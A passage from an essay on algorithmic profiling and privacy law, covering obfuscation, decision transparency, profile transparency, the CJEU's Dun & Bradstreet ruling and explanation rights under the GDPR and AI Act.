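Chatbots let companies infer more about people without their noticing. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) points out that conversations with chatbots are full of personal details that may together reveal things users don't expect. *Beyond PII* (2025) surveyed American adults in June and July 2025 about eight private attributes that a language model might infer from innocuous texts. It asked participants to estimate what could be inferred, and measured their concern once they knew about the inference. Concern about an inference is hard to study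 before people know about it, for the reason de Vries gives.

De Vries continued this work in her doctoral thesis at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, *Machine learning/Informational fundamental rights*, which she defended in October 2016, according to LSTS's *Ekaterina De Vries*. Its subtitle, *Makings of sameness and difference*, recalls the idem-identity of the article, but the thesis focuses more on law, examining how machine learning can infringe privacy, data protection and anti-discrimination law. In the Copenhagen talk announced in ETHOS Lab's *publicETHOS #8* (2016), she argued that existing privacy and anti-discrimination law might need to be extended. She also worked on DataBait, a tool that showed users of social networks what sensitive or commercially interesting information could be derived from their data.

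### Magnani on being visible

The title of Magnani's chapter, *Abducing personal data, destroying privacy* (2013), refers to abduction, or inference to an explanation. A doctor who infers measles from a rash and a fever is using abduction. So is a shop that sees a customer buying folic acid and unscented lotion and concludes that she is pregnant, although she may be shopping for her sister. De Vries describes profiling mainly as induction, in which the shop expects this customer to buy what similar customers bought. The shop can use induction to sell her a pram without anyone forming a view about why she wants one, whereas abduction produces a claim about her private life.

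Magnani warns that when external things store too much knowledge about people, they become dangerously visible, and others may shun or oppress them. He thinks people also need protection from *feeling* visible, because that feeling can make them more conventional, whether or not anyone is looking. Privacy therefore protects a person's freedom to develop. But he also regards producing knowledge, including ethical knowledge, as a duty in a technological world.

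Like de Vries, Magnani believes that identity lies partly outside the body. In *An Eco-Cognitive Perspective on the Philosophy of Information*, Magnani (2017) describes people online as cyborgs of flesh and electronic data. But he wants them to keep ownership of their destinies, whereas de Vries doubts that anyone ever had full control over who they are. Magnani can therefore object to profiling as interference, but de Vries has to explain why its influence is worse than that of a passport or a school song. Her best answer is that people can see and discuss the passport.

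She disagrees more sharply with Rouvroy, who claims that algorithmic government bypasses the subject and leaves people no occasion to become one. If Agamben is right, that cannot happen, because any apparatus that deals with living beings produces subjects of some kind. Mozer never had to explain himself to his house, yet he came to see himself as someone who was expected home. Rouvroy could answer that coming home early is only a change of habit, and that a subject in her sense must be able to give an account of himself to somebody.

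Magnani and Rouvroy also differ about conformity. Magnani expects it, as did FIDIS. Its *D7.7*, a report on profiling and radio-frequency tags, compared people with extensive digital records to Joseph K. in Kafka's *The Trial*. Such people may begin to normalise their behaviour because anything they do could later count against them. Rouvroy expects less conformity because the norms are hidden. Magnani's prediction may hold for systems people know about, such as Mozer's house, and Rouvroy's for systems they don't know about, such as the one that gives a passenger a secret score.

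This makes it risky to assume that showing people their profiles will free them. A driver who learns that her insurer counts late-night trips can dispute the inference or stop visiting her friends in the evening. FIDIS thought people should be able to rebuild their identities without institutions judging them entirely by their machine-readable past. For the driver, that would mean limiting what the insurer may do with the record of her trips, as well as letting her read it.

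## Three remedies: obfuscation, decision transparency and profile transparency

Data protection law relies heavily on data minimisation. For a driver, this would mean that her insurer records less about her, which would be the simplest way to protect her from the insurer. According to de Vries, however, the book's contributors agree that data minimisation cannot solve the problem of profiling.

In *On decision transparency, or how to enhance data protection*, Koops (2013) gives the reasons. A report for the Dutch data protection authority estimated that the average citizen appeared in 250 to 500 databases. Koops, a privacy scholar, has no idea what such databases hold about him. Other people and machines now produce more data about individuals than individuals produce themselves, so disclosing less reduces only the smaller share. Organisations also reuse data for unforeseen purposes. The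 right to correct false entries does not extend to wrong inferences.

Some of these points show only that organisations ignore the rules, which could equally be a reason to enforce them. Koops replies that strengthening users' control over their data is an appealing ideal with "a flavour of fighting last century's battle". But part of the old framework may still suit data mining. Hildebrandt (2019), in *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self*, argues that reliable machine learning itself requires a specified purpose, because researchers can't judge whether a model is good without knowing what it is for.

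Koops compares the relationship between institutions and individuals to a window through which institutions, from above, see individuals much better than individuals can see them. Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum propose making the window cloudier from above, while Koops and Hildebrandt prefer making it clearer from below.

### Obfuscation

Obfuscation means adding misleading or ambiguous data to make the collected data less useful to the collector. Nissenbaum helped develop TrackMeNot, a browser extension that sends invented searches to a search engine alongside the user's real ones. In an interview for The Christian Science Monitor's *How to hide your digital trail in plain sight*, Nissenbaum explains that Google was logging every search and that users had no say in what it did with the logs. Encryption can't solve this, because the search engine has to read a query to answer it.

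Brunton and Nissenbaum call obfuscation a "weapon of the weak", a phrase the political scientist James Scott used for the foot-dragging and feigned ignorance of peasants who could not risk open revolt. According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, Brunton and Nissenbaum recommend obfuscation only for people who cannot opt out, who face a more powerful and better-informed party, who do not know what that party does with their data, and who can rely on neither trust nor adequate safeguards.

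Critics object that obfuscation is dishonest. Brunton and Nissenbaum accept that obfuscators intend to deceive, but think whether this is wrong depends on why they do it and on whether the collector had a fair claim to accurate data. Critics also accuse obfuscators of free riding, since they spoil their own data but still use a service funded by other people's. Brunton and Nissenbaum answer that anyone may install a tool like TrackMeNot, that its users need not leave others worse off, and that companies alone set the terms of the exchange. This answer works best while few people obfuscate. If everyone did, an advertising-funded service might have to start charging, which would hurt the poorest users most.

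The most ambitious defence is in Brunton and Nissenbaum's book *Obfuscation*, published two years after their chapter. The philosopher John Rawls held that a just society permits inequalities only if they benefit its worst-off members. Brunton and Nissenbaum count people who are watched without knowing how it affects them among the less well-off. They argue that a just society should therefore let these people obfuscate, within ethical limits, even if this somewhat disadvantages the companies and governments watching them. But the powerful obfuscate too. *Hiding in Plain Sight*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, cites examples from the book, such as pro-government Twitter bots that disrupted protests and a government agency that slowed a court case by producing far too many documents. The Rawlsian argument gives grounds to condemn these uses by the powerful, but it doesn't remove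 their advantage in obfuscating.

In *On the Privacy of Web Search Based on Query Obfuscation* (2010), Sai Teja Peddinti and Nitesh Saxena tested how well TrackMeNot hides real searches, using the search histories that AOL had released. They trained standard machine-learning classifiers on each user's earlier searches and on the tool's decoys, then used them to separate new real searches from decoys. On average, the classifiers recognised about 49% of the real searches and mistook only about 0.02% of the decoys for real ones. If a user makes 100 real searches and TrackMeNot adds 1,000 decoys, such a classifier would pick out about 49 real searches and probably no decoys.

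The other 51 searches would stay hidden, but 49 are enough to build a profile. The test assumed that the search engine already knew some of the user's real searches, which is realistic for anyone who installs the tool after years of searching without it. Brunton and Nissenbaum also count obfuscation as a success if it only makes the collector spend more time or money sorting good data from bad, so the test does not show that obfuscation is pointless, although in this case off-the-shelf software did the sorting.

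### Decision transparency

Koops thinks obfuscation may be "more of a last resort than a front-line strategy". Under his own proposal, decision transparency, each decision an institution makes about a person would be open to scrutiny afterwards, including which data the institution used and how.

Koops develops decision transparency from David Heald's analysis of transparency in government, which distinguishes four directions. Upwards transparency lets rulers observe the ruled, and downwards transparency lets the ruled observe their rulers. Outwards transparency lets an organisation see out, and inwards transparency lets outsiders see in. Heald also describes three dimensions. Transparency can concern an event, such as a result, or the process behind it. It can come in retrospect or in real time. It can also be nominal or effective, and effective transparency requires "receptors" who can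 digest and use the information.

Koops finds that data protection law gives people too little downwards transparency, and mostly of the wrong kind. A privacy policy describes a process in advance, and its transparency is only nominal because hardly anyone reads it. He wants people to learn about outcomes soon after each decision, in a form that somebody can use. If the person affected can't use the information, consumer organisations, regulators, auditors or volunteers on the internet could. Koops cites experimental research on telecommunications which suggests that detailed information for a few knowledgeable users may improve a service when superficial information for everybody does not.

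Koops's main example is a Greek restaurant owner who wants to sell food on the street during a festival. The municipality refuses him a licence because a head of state is visiting and its risk assessment marks the owner as a security risk. Under decision transparency, officials would trace the refusal to the data entries that caused it. If the cause was a 20-year-old conviction for possessing drugs, the owner could argue on appeal that it has no bearing on the visitor's safety. If the algorithm is too complex to trace, independent auditors could examine how it generally treats different kinds of data. If the authorities resist, Koops suggests that the refused merchants ask the public to profile the authorities in return. Someone may discover that an official took drugs in the 1970s, or that a police horse once kicked a bystander after a champagne cork startled it.

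Obfuscation and decision transparency also conflict in this example. Koops would not necessarily show applicants the whole risk assessment, because dangerous people could then use obfuscation to beat it. More effective obfuscation therefore gives institutions a stronger excuse for secrecy.

Capable receptors may also be scarce. Hoepman, a computer scientist, compares this with open-source software, where anyone may inspect the code but a limited number of experts look mainly at a few prominent projects. Roig (2017), in *Safeguards for the right not to be subject to a decision*, adopts Koops's idea but doubts that an ordinary judge can assess an automated decision without help. Roig would have a data protection officer inside the organisation monitor the system continuously and pass the results to an outside authority.

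There may also be no decision to examine. Koops discusses number-plate cameras that help the police spot suspicious journeys. A driver whom officers stop unusually often can't point to any single decision against her, and the original flag may have spread through several police databases without its context. Koops proposes labelling such data so that people can trace it, which means regulating the process after all.

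### Profile transparency

Hildebrandt's remedy starts before an institution decides anything. In her chapter, *Profile transparency by design?*, she argues that people can contest a decision only if they are aware of it and can foresee its impact, so they need some idea of how machines are profiling them.

The underlying concept is double contingency, which Hildebrandt takes from the sociologists Talcott Parsons and Niklas Luhmann. In double contingency, two parties each act on what they think the other expects of them. A job applicant, for example, wears a suit because she thinks the interviewer will expect it. The interviewer knows this and reads little into the suit. The applicant may guess that too, and wear something more daring. Neither can be certain how the other will interpret their behavior, which leaves room for both misunderstanding and surprise. Hildebrandt thinks that people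 develop their sense of self through such exchanges, as they imagine how others see them and resist some of those imagined views.

Profiling lets a recruiting system use data about thousands of other people to predict how an applicant will behave, but she can't guess how the system will interpret her. Hildebrandt wants engineers to correct this imbalance by building tools that let people see how a system is likely to categorise them and what may happen as a result. Amazon offers a modest version of this by letting customers see which purchases led to a book recommendation and tell the system to ignore one that was a gift.

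Hildebrandt accepts that such transparency can never be complete. People have limited time and attention, so they would learn very little from a tool that displayed every calculation. She compares a good interface to the Renaissance technique of *chiaroscuro*, in which painters leave parts of a picture dark so that the rest stands out. Another reason comes from her theory of identity. In the 2019 article she calls people "incomputable", meaning that a machine can always compute a person's behaviour in more than one way, and each way yields a different possible identity. Even a full account of one model would therefore leave out the person's other possible identities. So she wants the people affected to take part in designing the systems, where they can argue for a different model.

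The chiaroscuro comparison leaves open who decides what stays hidden. An insurer that designs its own interface has an interest in showing the flattering parts. Koops reports Hildebrandt's view that the draft GDPR's duty to announce the intended effects of profiling in advance might be "revolutionary", but he suspects that people will pay as little attention to such announcements as they do to privacy policies.

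### A phone contract for €10 a month

A dispute from Vienna shows how the remedies compare in practice. A mobile phone operator refused a woman, called CK in the court papers, a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its result, and the case eventually came before the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU). These facts come from the court's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

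Obfuscation would have helped CK little, because it is useful for people who want a company to know less about them, and she needed a company to trust her. Her score was based partly on her date of birth, address and sex, which she could hardly disguise without lying to the operator. A lender that finds contradictory records about a customer may also treat the contradiction as a risk.

Koops's proposal fits the case much better. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good, even though it had rated her as unable to afford €10 a month. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was inadequate, but the company added nothing to it, and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. A second court then appointed an expert, a capable receptor in Koops's sense.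 The expert wanted the company to disclose the data, the formula, the value it had assigned to CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted it to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check all this.

The CJEU held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is a sufficient explanation, because the person has to be able to understand which of her data the company used. The company might instead tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Suppose an operator requires 100 points, and an applicant scores 95: 40 for her age, 30 for her address and 25 for having lived there for five years. If each year there is worth five points, the company can tell her that one more year at her address would have been enough. But a better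 postcode might also have been enough, and the company could mention the years and leave out the postcode.

A court could discover such an omission. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, the CJEU requires it to give the information to the regulator or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. As Koops recommended, CK gets a plain account and the technical detail goes to somebody equipped to check it.

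With Hildebrandt's profile transparency, CK could have seen before applying that the operator would probably refuse her. She might then have corrected an error, offered a deposit or gone to a competitor. But she might also have given up without applying, and then she could not have used the legal right to contest, which depends on there being a decision.

### The right to explanation

Before the GDPR took effect, lawyers disagreed about whether it gave people a right to have automated decisions explained. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, in *Why a right to explanation of automated decision-making does not exist*, distinguished an explanation of how a system works in general from an explanation of one specific decision. A company can explain how the system works before it decides anything, but it can explain a specific decision only afterwards.

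They argued that the GDPR guaranteed only the general kind. Article 22(3) lets people obtain human intervention, express their view and contest certain automated decisions, but does not mention explanations. The phrase "an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in recital 71, in the non-binding preamble. An earlier draft had included such a right, so its absence from the final articles looked deliberate. They therefore read Article 15(1)(h), which lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", as a limited "right to be informed".

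The CJEU held instead in 2025 that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and the result. The judges reasoned that the right is meant to help people contest decisions, which they cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons, and used recital 71 to support this. The ruling settles the main question against Wachter and colleagues, but their warning that any such right would cover few decisions still applies.

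### Which decisions the law covers

| Provision | Decisions covered | What the person gets |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Those based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects | Protection from such decisions, unless a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | At least the decisions that Article 22 covers | An explanation on request |
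| AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decisions based on the output of most kinds of high-risk AI system listed in the Act | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

The word "solely" also limited the 1995 Directive, and Koops warned in 2013 that the new regulation would miss decisions in which officials played some part. The CJEU narrowed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA calculated scores and banks decided on loans, so each could have said the other was responsible. The law firm Bristows explains in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that the court held the agency itself makes an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on its score. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which protects people who have never invoked it. A lender that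 gives real weight to other evidence can still fall outside the rule.

Article 86 of the AI Act is broader in one respect, because it applies even if a human makes the final decision. The Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, although a simple hand-written formula might not count as AI. Under the original timetable, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's main rules on high-risk systems, including the rules for classifying them, without changing the date for Article 86. This delay would let companies argue that Article 86 covers very little until the classification rules take effect.

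In November 2025 the Commission also proposed relaxing Article 22, so that a company could automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could have made it. The digital rights network EDRi reported in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that a draft circulated in the Council in early 2026 left this change out. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks with the European Parliament could begin only once the Parliament had settled its own position. The existing Article 22 applies in the meantime.

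### When an explanation is not enough

Suppose Dun & Bradstreet explains CK's score perfectly, showing that people of her age in her district often fail to pay. It then listens to her objections but keeps the score. Koops and Hildebrandt think a prediction can be acceptable if the person has had an effective chance to contest it, so they could accept this score even though CK's objections failed.

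Kerr would ask whether the company was entitled to presume this about her at all, since she is not responsible for her neighbours' unpaid bills. The GDPR offers little help, because it lets people contest an automated decision but does not say which objections must succeed. Its prohibition concerns how an institution decides, so a clerk who carefully considers the same prediction and agrees with it may lawfully refuse CK. Only a few rules limit the content of predictions, including the AI Act's ban on certain crime predictions and the GDPR's restrictions on using sensitive data such as health records.

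Kerr's limits would still depend on Koops's transparency. If the company had to tell CK that it would have accepted a man with the same record, she would have evidence of sex discrimination. Without an explanation, she would find it nearly impossible to enforce a ban on using sex in the score. The disagreement is therefore about what should happen once everybody understands the prediction. Koops's restaurant owner is an easy case because the old drug conviction is irrelevant, but a relevant but unfair correlation would be harder.

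Rouvroy doubts that an explanation of this kind addresses CK at all. If CK learns that one more year at the same address would have changed the result, she learns what result slightly different data would have produced. Nobody has asked her whether she pays her bills, or why she moved. The right to express her point of view could give her a chance to discuss this, if her answer can change the outcome. CK got her case before judges, as the travellers on the no-fly list did, but it took her years of litigation over a phone contract.
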